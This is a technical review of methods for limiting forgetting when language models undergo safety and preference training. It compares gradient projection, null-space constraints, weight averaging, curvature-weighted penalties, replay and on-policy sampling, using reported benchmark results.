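| Basis refreshed | StrongReject | SimpleQA | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 63.6 | 1.57 | 63.2 |
| Never | 65.1 | 1.50 | 60.8 |
| Every 10 steps | 65.0 | 2.91 | 61.9 |
| Every 5 steps | 72.6 | 3.35 | 63.4 |
| Every 2 steps | 80.6 | 3.49 | 59.9 |

A basis computed once, at the start, did not protect recall at all. The run has only 78 steps (10,000 pairs in batches of 128), so the basis stopped being useful quickly. It may also have been inaccurate from the start, because each refresh uses only a small batch of reference examples. Refreshing the basis more often averages out these errors over the run and tracks the gradients as they change.

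The StrongReject results in the first column are harder to explain. Projection should slow progress on safety, or at best leave it unchanged, yet the score rose as the constraint became more current. Something besides the removal of conflicting components probably contributed, but the paper doesn't identify it.

### What the recall scores measure

On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, Llama's scores correspond to about 82 correct answers before safety training, 12 after it and 142 with projection. These differences are too large to come from the choice of questions, but Sun and colleagues give no error bars, so we don't know how much the scores would vary between training runs. The paper does show some variation, listing two scores, 90.0 and 87.1, for what seems to be the same projected Qwen model on a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

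The rise from 82 correct answers to 142 is also not preservation, since a model that merely kept its knowledge would have stayed near 82. Hess and colleagues point out that strict orthogonal projection rules out further improvement on old tasks because it removes helpful components of the update along with harmful ones. The projected model may have attempted more questions than the original, and with thousands of questions it couldn't answer reliably, a few dozen extra guesses could easily have been right.

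The opposite change could explain much of the loss under ordinary training. Every preferred answer in the safety data was a refusal, so the model may have learned to decline ordinary questions too, even when it retained the facts needed to answer them. Llama's MMLU score supports this explanation, since it fell by only two points when SimpleQA fell by 85%. Counting declined answers separately from wrong ones would help test it, but the paper reports only the share of correct answers.

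The gains may depend on reference data that resemble the tests. HaluEval's factual questions are much like SimpleQA's, and protecting the HaluEval direction alone raised Qwen's SimpleQA score after DPO from 1.57 to 3.17, while protecting the UltraFeedback direction alone raised it only to 1.94. To test whether the gains required this similarity, Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 grade-school math problems during SFT. The SimpleQA score still rose from 0.79 to 3.44, and scores on two mathematics competitions also improved.

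This shows that the method doesn't need reference questions like those in the test. But the gradient from a set of arithmetic problems is unlikely to mark where a model stores trivia. Math problems and HaluEval questions both have definite answers, so the protected direction may represent committing to an answer instead of refusing. If so, projection would stop refusals from spreading to questions the model should answer. Preventing that interference is worthwhile, but it is little evidence that projection protects stored facts.

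The paper's summary score, the average gain, is less useful than the individual results. For Llama, it was 19.7 with ordinary SFT and DPO and 33.0 with projection. These figures match an average of the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, which gives much more weight to tests with low starting scores. The rise in SimpleQA from 1.90 to 3.28 counts as a 73% gain, while the fall in IFEval from 67.3 to 57.7 counts as only a 14% loss. Without SimpleQA, ordinary training would have the higher average gain, at 31.4 compared with 28.6 for projection.

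The method takes fairly little time and data, though. SFT on Qwen took 1 hour 49 minutes without projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general data mixed in. Using only 50 reference examples per skill protected recall about as well as using 200.

### Protecting a layer's inputs

OGPSA protects the model's average loss on its reference examples. An older approach protects how each layer responds to the inputs it received during old tasks. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) introduced the best-known version, GPM, and tested it on image classification. After each task, GPM stores the smallest set of directions that preserves the information in the network's internal representations. It then keeps later updates at right angles to all the stored directions.

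*Spectral Imbalance Causes Forgetting in Low-Rank Continual Adaptation* (2026) sets out the procedure for a version that stores gradient directions:

1. Collect the gradients from the task the model has just learned.
2. Subtract the parts that lie along directions already in the memory.
3. Apply a singular value decomposition to the remainder.
4. Add the strongest new directions until the memory accounts for 95% of the squared size of the gradients.

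Inputs and gradients are closely related because a gradient step on one input changes a layer's response only to inputs that overlap with it, as in the simple model of how new facts disturb old ones. *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (2025) uses this relation to prove that any number of projected gradient steps leaves the layer's outputs on old inputs unchanged. The proof requires plain gradient steps and stored directions that fully cover the old inputs.

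Sun and colleagues tried GPM in Qwen's SFT stage. It raised IFEval from 57.3 to 61.9, close to OGPSA's 63.0, with similar safety scores. But SimpleQA rose only from 0.79 to 1.06, compared with 3.61 for OGPSA. They also tested STAIR, a safety method that trained on 20,000 mixed examples. It scored 4.55 on SimpleQA but only 27.0 on IFEval.

### NSPO

*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Its method, NSPO, builds on GRPO. The reward came from Llama Guard 4, a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe.

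Before training, NSPO passes 1,000 examples of common-sense, mathematics and coding tasks through the model and records the inputs to each layer. For each layer, these inputs form the columns of a matrix $K$, with one column per token. NSPO then confines the layer's weight update $\Delta W$ to the null space of these inputs, so that $\Delta W K=0$.

To find such updates, Niu and colleagues computed the eigenvectors of $KK^{\top}$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the inputs' squared components along its eigenvector, so if it is zero, no input has a component in that direction. They formed a matrix $\hat U$ from the eigenvectors along which they would allow updates, then multiplied each gradient by $\hat U\hat U^{\top}$ to remove its components in all other directions.

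In practice the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. A thousand examples contain many more tokens than a layer has input directions, so most directions are used at least slightly. Niu and colleagues therefore treated every eigenvalue up to 0.0005 as zero. *LibContinual* (2025) describes a similar approximation in Adam-NSCL, an earlier null-space method that keeps the directions whose singular values are at most a fixed multiple of the smallest one.

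NSPO also drops the KL penalty. Niu and colleagues argue that the penalty pulls the model back toward an unsafe starting point, while the projection limits only changes that would affect general skills. They compared three versions of the training:

- **GRPO without the penalty** made the models safe but clearly reduced their general abilities.
- **GRPO with the penalty** preserved those abilities but gave up much of the safety.
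- **NSPO** achieved both.

This is the paper's most informative comparison, because the other methods it tests use different objectives. However, it covers only one penalty strength, and a weaker or stronger penalty might have offered a better balance. The paper also gives conflicting values for that strength, with $\beta$ as 0.1 in the main text and 0.001 in the appendix.

The next table compares NSPO with two of the other methods. "Safety DPO" trains the model to prefer whichever answer has the safer label, and BFPO trains it on labels for both safety and helpfulness. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench columns show the percentage of harmful replies, so lower is better. AlpacaEval here measures how often a judge preferred the model's replies to those of a much weaker model.

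| Model | Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MMLU | Grade-school math | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | None | 7.5 | 34.2 | 63.8 | 75.4 | 96.2 |
| | Safety DPO | 5.7 | 14.8 | 57.8 | 62.6 | 93.6 |
| | BFPO | 4.2 | 29.7 | 64.0 | 78.3 | 97.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.2 | 16.8 | 63.6 | 76.4 | 93.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 71.7 | 81.7 | 94.4 |
| | Safety DPO | 18.3 | 40.9 | 71.4 | 80.7 | 94.5 |
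| | BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 71.7 | 83.9 | 95.2 |
| | NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 71.7 | 82.0 | 94.3 |

NSPO made both models much safer and left nearly all of their general scores within about a point of where they started. The largest drop was three points, for Llama on AlpacaEval. BFPO kept general ability just as well without any projection, but its safety gains were much smaller.

None of the seven general benchmarks tests open-ended factual recall, so these results don't establish whether NSPO also protects it. The two knowledge tests, MMLU and SuperGPQA, are multiple choice, and MMLU scores barely changed in Sun's experiments even when SimpleQA scores collapsed.

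As with OGPSA, some of the reference data came from the same sources as the tests, in this case the grade-school math problems and AlpacaEval. This overlap seems to have made little difference. Qwen scored 83.2% on the math problems when Niu and colleagues built the projection from code alone, and 82.9% when they built it from mathematics alone.

The exact cut-off also mattered little. Raising it a hundredfold, from 0.0005 to 0.05, changed Qwen's math score only from 82.2% to 82.0%. Most of the differences between settings are within the margin of error, although the paper concludes that mixed data and a moderate cut-off work best. Qwen seems to have kept its general abilities under quite different null spaces, so they may not depend on satisfying the constraint very precisely.

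Dropping the penalty has a downside that these benchmarks don't measure. Without it, the reward alone determines which answers the model converges on for safety prompts, and Korbak and Perez expect collapse in that case. The projection protects behavior on general prompts but doesn't keep the answers to safety prompts varied. This lack of variety may be acceptable for refusals, but it would be a serious problem if the preferences concerned ordinary conversation.

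### How far the guarantees reach

OGPSA's guarantee is first-order, meaning that it ignores the curvature of the loss. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, work out what this leaves uncontrolled. At each step, the change in the loss on old examples is the sum of four terms:

- the part along the stored reference gradient, which projection sets to zero or below
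- the error from using a small reference set in place of all the old behavior
- the error from using a gradient computed several steps ago
- the effect of curvature over a step of finite size.

A variant of one of their examples shows how quickly the last two can add up. Let the old loss be $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$ and start at $(1,0)$, where the gradient is $(1,0)$. Ten steps of $(0,0.1)$ are all at right angles to that gradient, yet they lead to $(1,1)$, where the loss is twice as high. If we instead recompute the gradient before every step and move the same distance at right angles to it, the loss still rises, but only by about 10%. Refreshing the gradient therefore helps a great deal, as it did for OGPSA.

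NSPO's guarantee is stronger in this respect. For a linear layer, $\Delta WK=0$ leaves the outputs on the sampled inputs exactly unchanged, whatever the step size. If every layer meets the condition, each one also passes unchanged inputs to the next, so $K$ remains accurate.

The guarantee becomes approximate because of the cut-off. For an update that lies entirely in the free directions, the total squared change in a layer's outputs on the sampled inputs is

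$$\|\Delta W K\|^2\le 0.0005\,\|\Delta W\|^2.$$

This limit is tight unless the weights change a lot. But harmful requests are also ordinary prose, so most of their representation probably lies along the protected directions. Training can change the model's response to them only through the small remaining part, which may take larger weight changes. Niu and colleagues' plots suggest that NSPO moved the weights further than GRPO did, although the plots use t-SNE, which does not represent distances reliably.

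The projection does not guarantee protection for inputs outside the sample. It protects them to the extent that they use the same directions as the sampled inputs, which is plausible for another math problem but less certain for a rare fact or an uncommon language.

Both derivations also assume plain gradient descent, but developers nearly always train language models with Adam or a variant. Adam divides each coordinate of the averaged gradient by that coordinate's recent typical size. Suppose the protected direction is $(1,1)$ and projection leaves the gradient $(2,-2)$, which is at right angles to it. If the recent sizes are 1 and 2, Adam turns this gradient into $(2,-1)$, which is no longer at right angles to $(1,1)$, so the update restores some of the movement along the protected direction that the projection had removed.

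*Continual Learning with Scaled Gradient Projection* (2023) found that when agents learned three games in a row, projecting the gradient before passing it to Adam led to catastrophic forgetting. Projecting Adam's output instead solved the problem.

Ma and colleagues found the reverse. They trained a compressed version of Mistral 7B with LoRA adapters to label the sentiment of texts with codes, then checked whether it still correctly answered questions it had answered correctly before. The first column of results covers 23 such questions, and the second covers 120 others with stricter scoring. "Separate constraints" means one constraint for each category of old behavior, instead of one for the average.

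| Projection | Old answers kept | Old answers kept, strict | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 3.7% | 92.4% |
| Before Adam, one constraint | 97.8% | 54.6% | 92.0% |
| After Adam, one constraint | 7.1% | 3.7% | 93.2% |
| Before Adam, separate constraints | 96.7% | 77.4% | 89.0% |
| After Adam, separate constraints | 70.7% | 24.3% | 93.6% |

Projecting after Adam satisfied the single constraint at every step and still protected almost nothing.

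The two findings may be compatible, because the methods protect different things. In the game-playing agents, the protected subspaces cover many directions in each layer, and an exact projection preserves the layer's outputs. Ma and colleagues protected only one direction, an average gradient. Making the final step orthogonal to one direction prevents very little, while removing that direction before Adam changes everything Adam accumulates afterward. If this is right, OGPSA projects at the better point, before the optimizer. NSPO also projects the gradient, but its guarantee would be safer if the projection came after Adam. None of these experiments used preference data, so this remains to be tested in preference training.

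The method with the best-looking result in the table, one constraint before Adam, lost most of the old answers partway through training. The share of the 23 old answers that the model kept fell to 30% after 16 updates and was still only 37% after 64, before recovering to 98% by the end. Stopping early would have produced a much worse model.

The lost answers were probably hidden rather than erased. Without projection, 886 of 960 replies to the stricter questions contained one of the new sentiment codes, so the model was applying its new task to unrelated questions. Unwanted refusals after safety training would be the same kind of error.

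Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) give a theoretical argument in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that protection of this kind must fail, although they studied the opposite problem, in which harmless fine-tuning erodes a model's safety. They assume that safety depends on a few sensitive directions and that the new task's gradient starts out at right angles to them. Curvature can then bend the path of training toward those directions. The distance moved along them grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling a short run could multiply the damage by 16.

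Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projections and other first-order defenses are insufficient, but their theorem describes training that starts at right angles to the sensitive directions and then runs without constraint. If a method projects every plain gradient step away from the same fixed directions, the weights never move along them. It can still fail if the sensitive directions change during training, which would fit the result that OGPSA needs refreshing.

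### Preferences learned in sequence

Projection can also keep training on a new preference from undoing an earlier one. Models trained first to be harmless and then to be helpful often lose much of their harmlessness. *OrthAlign* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is designed to prevent this by giving each preference its own subspace.

The method first trains a LoRA adapter on harmlessness and applies a singular value decomposition to the resulting update. Directions with large singular values carry most of what the model learned, and those with small values are candidates for the next preference. Because new training may strengthen these candidate directions, Lin and colleagues raise the smallest $k$ singular values to the average of the large ones and measure how much the reward on safety prompts changes. They choose the largest $k$ that keeps the change within a set tolerance, then confine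 the next preference's updates to those $k$ output directions.

Llama 3 and Mistral models were trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and truthfulness in turn. The helpfulness and truthfulness data came from either UltraFeedback or HelpSteer2. The table compares the final models with ones trained by ordinary DPO. Harmlessness is the share of replies to harmful requests that are safe, helpfulness is a win rate, and truthfulness is a score on TruthfulQA.

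| Model and data | Harmless, DPO | Harmless, OrthAlign | Helpful, DPO | Helpful, OrthAlign | Truthful, DPO | Truthful, OrthAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, UltraFeedback | 52.7 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 71.6 | 67.0 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3, HelpSteer2 | 51.9 | 91.3 | 72.9 | 68.8 | 66.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 27.1 | 78.0 | 72.9 | 75.5 | 66.6 | 65.3 |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 39.2 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 67.1 | 66.0 | 65.3 |

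OrthAlign ended with 35 to 51 points more harmlessness than DPO. It was no less helpful than DPO with UltraFeedback, but four to six points less helpful with HelpSteer2. The harmlessness gains are much larger than any of OPLoRA's gains, perhaps because helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, so there is more interference to prevent.

The size of the subspace involves an uneven tradeoff. In a test with two preferences, enlarging the subspace from 12 directions to 26 lowered harmlessness from 93.8% to 81.3%, while helpfulness stayed between about 64% and 66% from 14 directions upward. The model seems to have needed only a small subspace to learn the second preference, helpfulness.

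The theory behind OrthAlign is weaker than its results. The projection covers only the output side, so a safety prompt can still trigger the second update and change the layer's output, as with OPLoRA's left projection alone. The paper's main theorem also limits how much an update can raise the safety score, but a guarantee would need to limit how much the update can lower that score.

The main experiments measured only the three trained preferences, so they don't show whether OrthAlign preserves knowledge from pretraining. Protecting the original weights also doesn't necessarily protect what a model learns later. Ma and colleagues used OPLoRA while training a Mistral model to classify news, then sentiment, and then to extract information from text. The protected directions of the original weights stayed intact to within rounding error, but accuracy fell from 86% to 74% on news and from 93%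 to 70% on sentiment. There were only two runs, but the losses make sense because the model learned those tasks after the method chose which directions to protect. A developer who wants to keep what SFT taught a model should therefore measure the protected directions after SFT, just before preference training.

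## Do penalties, replay and weight averaging do better?

Unlike projection, which blocks some weight changes completely, the other main continual-learning methods allow any change. Penalties increase the training loss as the model moves away from its starting point, replay mixes old data into the new training data, and weight averaging undoes part of the change after unrestricted training.

### The first broad comparison

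*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023, a different group from OrthAlign's) compared penalties, replay and weight averaging in preference training. It used OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model, because the pretraining data is public and some of it could be replayed. After SFT on user-shared conversations, the model was trained on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, mainly by rejection sampling. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model picked the best answer to each prompt, and the model learned to imitate those answers.

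They measured the alignment tax by comparing the result with the SFT model on common sense, reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, much as Ouyang's group had done. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings tried |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Ends training sooner | 2, 4, 6 or 8 rounds |
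| L1 and L2 penalties | Charge for the size of the weight change | 5 strengths each |
| LoRA | Limits the rank of the weight change | Ranks 16 to 512 |
| Distillation | Charges for changes in the model's output | 3 strengths |
| Weight averaging | Mixes the weights from before and after training | Ratios from 0 to 1 |

Lin and colleagues plotted reward against retained ability for every setting. Each method reduced the loss of ability but also reduced the reward. Averaging the weights after training had a better tradeoff than nearly all the other methods, including averaging them during training. It combines the SFT weights $\theta_0$ with the preference-trained weights $\theta$ as $(1-\alpha)\theta_0+\alpha\theta$. The developer can choose $\alpha$ afterwards, so one training run provides the whole range of tradeoffs.

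The comparison was probably unfair to LoRA, which used the same learning rate as full fine-tuning but usually needs one about ten times higher. This could explain why adapters placed only in the feed-forward layers needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward.

To test the other methods, they collected winning answers from one unprotected run, then trained new models on that fixed set, starting from the SFT model. This also differs from ordinary preference training, because it is closer to SFT on well-chosen answers than to RLHF or DPO.

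Lin and colleagues tested replay by adding between a quarter of a token and four tokens of pretraining data for every token of preference data. Replay did better than weight averaging on reading comprehension but worse on common sense and translation. They suspect that the replayed sample was too small to cover every ability. The preference data had 400 million tokens, so the largest replay set had 1.6 billion, or about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining data (the paper gives 0.03%). A targeted sample might do better than a random one. Sun and colleagues found that general preference data helped Llama's recall but reduced its safety.

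Weight averaging also had a much better tradeoff than the usual KL penalty in PPO. That test covered only three penalty strengths, from 0.05 to 0.2, because training collapsed with weaker ones.

### Averaging layer by layer

Lin and colleagues then divided the model's 26 layers into three blocks and averaged the weights of one block at a time. Averaging only the block nearest the input improved both the reward and the retained abilities, and it also did so in models trained with DPO and PPO.

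Lin and colleagues' explanation uses a simplified classifier that relies on many weak features, each of which sometimes fails. Two models that use different features for similar tasks are unlikely to fail together, so their average is more reliable than either. If each model uses $n$ features and they share $n_o$ of them, averaging multiplies the quantity that determines accuracy by $\sqrt{2n/(n+n_o)}$. This factor is about 1.41 if they share no features and 1 if they share all of them. Averaging doesn't help if the tasks have nothing in common. Lin and colleagues argue that chatting and translating overlap most in the early layers, which process basic properties of words.

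The theory may not explain much of the result. Preference training starts from the SFT weights, so the two models presumably share most of their features. If they do, the predicted gain is close to zero.

Heterogeneous model averaging (HMA) gives each block its own ratio while keeping the mean ratio fixed. It chooses the ratios that make the averaged model most likely to reproduce about 2,000 high-reward answers from the preference-trained model, so it needs no data about the abilities it is meant to preserve. HMA had a better tradeoff than uniform averaging with all three training algorithms. Splitting the model into six or nine blocks raised the reward but lowered reading comprehension.

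They also applied HMA to two public DPO models from the Zephyr family. GPT-4 compared the models' replies with its own to calculate the win rates.

| Model | Win rate | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| With HMA | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr 7B Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
| With HMA | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

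Every score rose with averaging, so the table shows no trade-off, but the gains are small and have no error bars. The table also leaves out the SFT models, so it doesn't show how much of the alignment tax HMA removed.

For both methods, the paper recommends $\alpha=0.2$, which it reports reduces the tax without lowering the reward. Under its formula, this value would keep only a fifth of the change from preference training, but 0.2 seems more likely to be the share of the SFT weights.

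Averaging looks less exceptional in later results. In CapTrack and in Sun's safety experiments, merging preserved general abilities only by losing some of what the model had learned. Neither study repeated Lin's full comparison. Lin's tests included multiple-choice science questions, which require some factual knowledge, but did not measure calibration, variety, or recall of facts without answer options or a supporting text. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) examines merging as a remedy for poor calibration.

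### Penalties weighted by curvature

L1 and L2 penalties treat all weights alike, although changing some weights does far more damage than changing others. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a method from 2017, charges more for changing the sensitive ones:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2.$$

$F_i$ is the average squared derivative of the old data's log probability with respect to weight $i$. It estimates the curvature of the loss on that data, or how quickly the loss rises as the weight changes. If $F$ is 100 for one weight and 1 for another, changing the first by 0.1 raises the estimated loss as much as changing the second by 1.

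As $\lambda$ grows, EWC approaches a strict restriction in which only weights with $F_i=0$ can move. At moderate values, a sensitive weight can still change if that reduces the new task's loss enough. But EWC penalizes each weight separately, so it discourages changing two sensitive weights together even when the combined change would be harmless.

*Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) adapted this idea to LoRA. Its method, LaLoRA, estimates the curvature just before training, and only for the adapter matrices $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, changing $A$ alone has no effect on the output. The estimated curvature for $A$ is therefore zero, and the penalty restricts only $B$.

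The experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, trained on grade-school mathematics with rank-16 adapters, and measured retention on three tests of common sense and science. For LaLoRA and the L2 penalty, the table gives one setting chosen to favor learning and another to favor retention. MiLoRA has no such setting.

| Method | Setting favors | Retained | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | | 60.9% | 24.8% |
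| MiLoRA | | 62.3% | 24.2% |
| L2 penalty | Learning | 63.3% | 24.8% |
| LaLoRA | Learning | 63.5% | 25.3% |
| L2 penalty | Retention | 65.7% | 18.4% |
| LaLoRA | Retention | 64.9% | 24.0% |

(The text of the paper once gives the last retention score as 65.9%.)

At the settings that favor learning, using curvature information changed the results by half a point or less, while mathematics scores varied by one or two points between runs. At the settings that favor retention, the L2 penalty scored more than six points below LoRA in mathematics, and LaLoRA scored less than one point below it. Weighting by curvature seems to help mainly when the penalty is strong, because a strong L2 penalty also holds back weights that could change safely. Sliwa and colleagues tried values of $\lambda$ from 1 to a million. Higher values generally reduced forgetting but made learning slower or less complete.

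LaLoRA needs little data. One small batch from each of the three retention datasets was enough, and data from just one reduced forgetting on all three. More detailed curvature estimates did not help. The main open question is whether the method works for preference training, since all these experiments used supervised training on mathematics.

### Does the change in output predict forgetting?

EWC can also be seen as a low-compute way to preserve a model's output. For a small weight change, the KL divergence on the old data is approximately half the curvature-weighted squared change, which is the quantity EWC penalizes. Measuring the change in output directly might therefore predict forgetting better than any measure of the weights.

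In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO that rewarded only correct answers. GRPO barely reduced scores on six general tests, even without a KL penalty. SFT models that were equally good at the new task had forgotten much more.

To find out why, Shenfeld and colleagues ran a much smaller experiment. They first trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then trained it on a version of the digit task in which any even digit was a correct answer for an even one, and any odd digit for an odd one. Many different networks can solve this task perfectly. They recorded how much each network forgot about clothing and fitted curves to see which measure of change best predicted this forgetting. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting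 that a curve accounts for.

| Change measured | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the starting model's answers | 0.96 |
| KL divergence on the new task, averaged over the trained model's answers | 0.93 |
| Internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |
| Weights, weighted by curvature as in EWC | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, sum of absolute changes | 0.34 |

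The $R^2$ of 0.96 comes from a small image classifier. For the language models, KL divergence had an $R^2$ of 0.71, and the paper gives no $R^2$ for the other measures.

The direction of a weight change may still matter, because the weight measures in the table mostly capture size. None measures how much an update overlaps with the inputs of old tasks, which is what null-space projection controls. Projection may even break the link between KL divergence and forgetting, since NSPO greatly changed how models answered harmful requests but hardly lowered their general scores.

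Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to training on answers sampled from the model itself. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and gives wrong answers the remaining 0.3. RL rewards both correct answers, so it can reach perfect accuracy by raising their probabilities in proportion, to 0.71 and 0.29, for a KL divergence of 0.36 from the starting model. If an SFT dataset contains only the second answer, training pushes its probability toward 1 and the divergence toward 1.61.

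Forgetting seems to depend less on the algorithm than on the distribution it trains the model toward. The small network forgot even less with SFT than with reinforcement learning when the SFT labels were calculated to minimize the divergence.

The theorem covers only rewards of 0 or 1, so all correct answers score the same. A preference reward model gives graded scores. Without a KL penalty, these scores favor a single answer, even if producing it takes the model far from where it started. RLHF may therefore keep less of this natural protection.

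### Why two studies disagree about KL divergence

Chen, Razin and colleagues (*Retaining by Doing*, 2026) also found that models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but they doubt that KL divergence is the reason. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models on instruction following, MMLU or Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target. SFT used correct answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows changes in percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, with losses averaged over the tasks the model was not trained on.

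| Trained on | SFT, gain | SFT, loss elsewhere | GRPO, gain | GRPO, loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. A simpler algorithm, REINFORCE, learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Chen and colleagues conclude that the protection against forgetting comes from on-policy data, meaning answers that the current model generates.

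SFT on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it learned about as much from SFT as it did with the larger model's answers, with mild forgetting or none.

They report a correlation of only 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting, across 18 runs with two small models, three tasks and three training methods. That is equivalent to an $R^2$ of 0.27 for a straight-line fit, well below the 0.71 reported by Shenfeld and colleagues, though they fitted curves.

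Much of the disagreement seems to come from combining different tasks. One Countdown run had a divergence of 70.6 and no loss elsewhere, while an MMLU run had a divergence of 39.3 and lost 34.6 points. But the six instruction-following runs rank in the same order by divergence as by forgetting. So KL divergence seems useful for comparing runs on the same task, but no fixed amount is safe for every task.

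Even within a task, divergence isn't a complete explanation. On MMLU, the small Llama model lost more after training on its own initial answers than on the larger model's answers, although it diverged less. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), which uses another measure of drift, two runs drifted almost equally far, but one retained 83% of the old performance and the other 95%.

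*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the divergence on the old task limits how much a model can forget. It argues that limiting the divergence on new data protects the old task only if the new data is similar to the old task's data. The penalty in RLHF covers only the preference prompts, which may be why it protected so little in Lin's experiments.

Learned preferences can fade in the same way. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) fine-tuned preference-trained models on mathematics and found that the models' safety and helpfulness scores fell as they diverged further from the original model.

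### Fixed data and DPO

Standard DPO trains on fixed answer pairs, so it lacks the protection of on-policy data. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with SimPO, a relative of DPO, using pairs of correct and incorrect answers to science questions. SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT. Training only on the model's own correct answers, sampled afresh throughout, preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO. The protection therefore came from using the model's own answers, not from learning from bad answers as well as good ones.

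SimPO is an imperfect substitute for DPO because it has no reference model, and in this test all its training answers came from outside the model. In CapTrack, DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, so training on fixed pairs doesn't always do serious damage. The effect probably depends on how familiar the answers are to the model. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed far more weights when the training answers were unlike the model's own.

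SFT studies also suggest that models forget less when the training text is familiar to them. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more broadly. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to "confident conflicts", tokens that the model considers unlikely because it confidently predicts something else. Ignoring these tokens during training nearly eliminated forgetting. This might work less well in preference training, because some of these tokens may be what raters want the model to learn.

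A developer could make DPO more on-policy by having the current model write both answers in each pair. Chen's results suggest that doing this once at the start isn't enough, but doing it once per pass through the data may be. The new answers must be judged each time, which is cheap with a reward model but not with people. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) combines nearly on-policy answers with a loss related to DPO to reduce forgetting, but it trains models to reason rather than to follow preferences.

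On-policy sampling doesn't guarantee a small change to the model either. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) studies self-distillation in which a model trains on its own answers while a teacher version of the same model supplies a target for every token. The paper proves that these targets generally move the model further than it needs to move to succeed at the task.

Changing the SFT stage may help more, since that stage seems to cause more forgetting. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) limits how far SFT moves a model from its previous behavior. Its Qwen3 4B models kept more general ability than models trained with standard SFT, both before and after DPO.

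### Learning six sets of preferences

Continual-learning methods can also protect one set of preferences while a model learns the next. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six preference datasets in a row, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Each method used SFT and then DPO, and a language model judged the answers. "Change" is the average difference between a dataset's score just after the model learned it and its score at the end.

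| Method | Approach | Change | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No protection | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| GEM | Constrains gradients using stored examples | −10.5 | 45.2 |
| EWC | Curvature-weighted penalty | −11.8 | 46.2 |
| O-LoRA | Perpendicular adapters | −18.3 | 48.7 |
| Replay | Mixes in old preference pairs | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| LifeAlign | Replay, a new loss and partial projection | +1.3 | 57.4 |
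| Joint training | All six datasets at once | | 57.0 |

Replay did best among the standard methods, although it had failed to beat weight averaging in Lin's experiments. The replayed data had to represent all of pretraining in those experiments, but only a few preference datasets here. O-LoRA forgot the most but finished close to replay because it had learned more to begin with.

LifeAlign changes the DPO loss so that the model spends less effort on pairs it has already learned. If $m=\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$, the new loss is

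$$-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^2\log\sigma(m).$$

Li and colleagues describe this as nearly identical to DPO for new pairs, but the gradient for a new pair is about 60% as strong as DPO's, falling to about 3% when $\sigma(m)$ reaches 0.9. This rapid fading might also stop DPO from pushing far past its optimum, which could preserve some variety, but they didn't test that.

After each dataset, LifeAlign keeps enough of the strongest directions in the LoRA update to account for 90% of its squared size. It then splits the update into a part that overlaps with earlier updates and a part at right angles to them. It adds all of the right-angle part and half of the overlapping part. This worked better than removing the overlapping part entirely, as strict projection would, or keeping all of it. Some of the overlap was probably useful to both old and new preferences.

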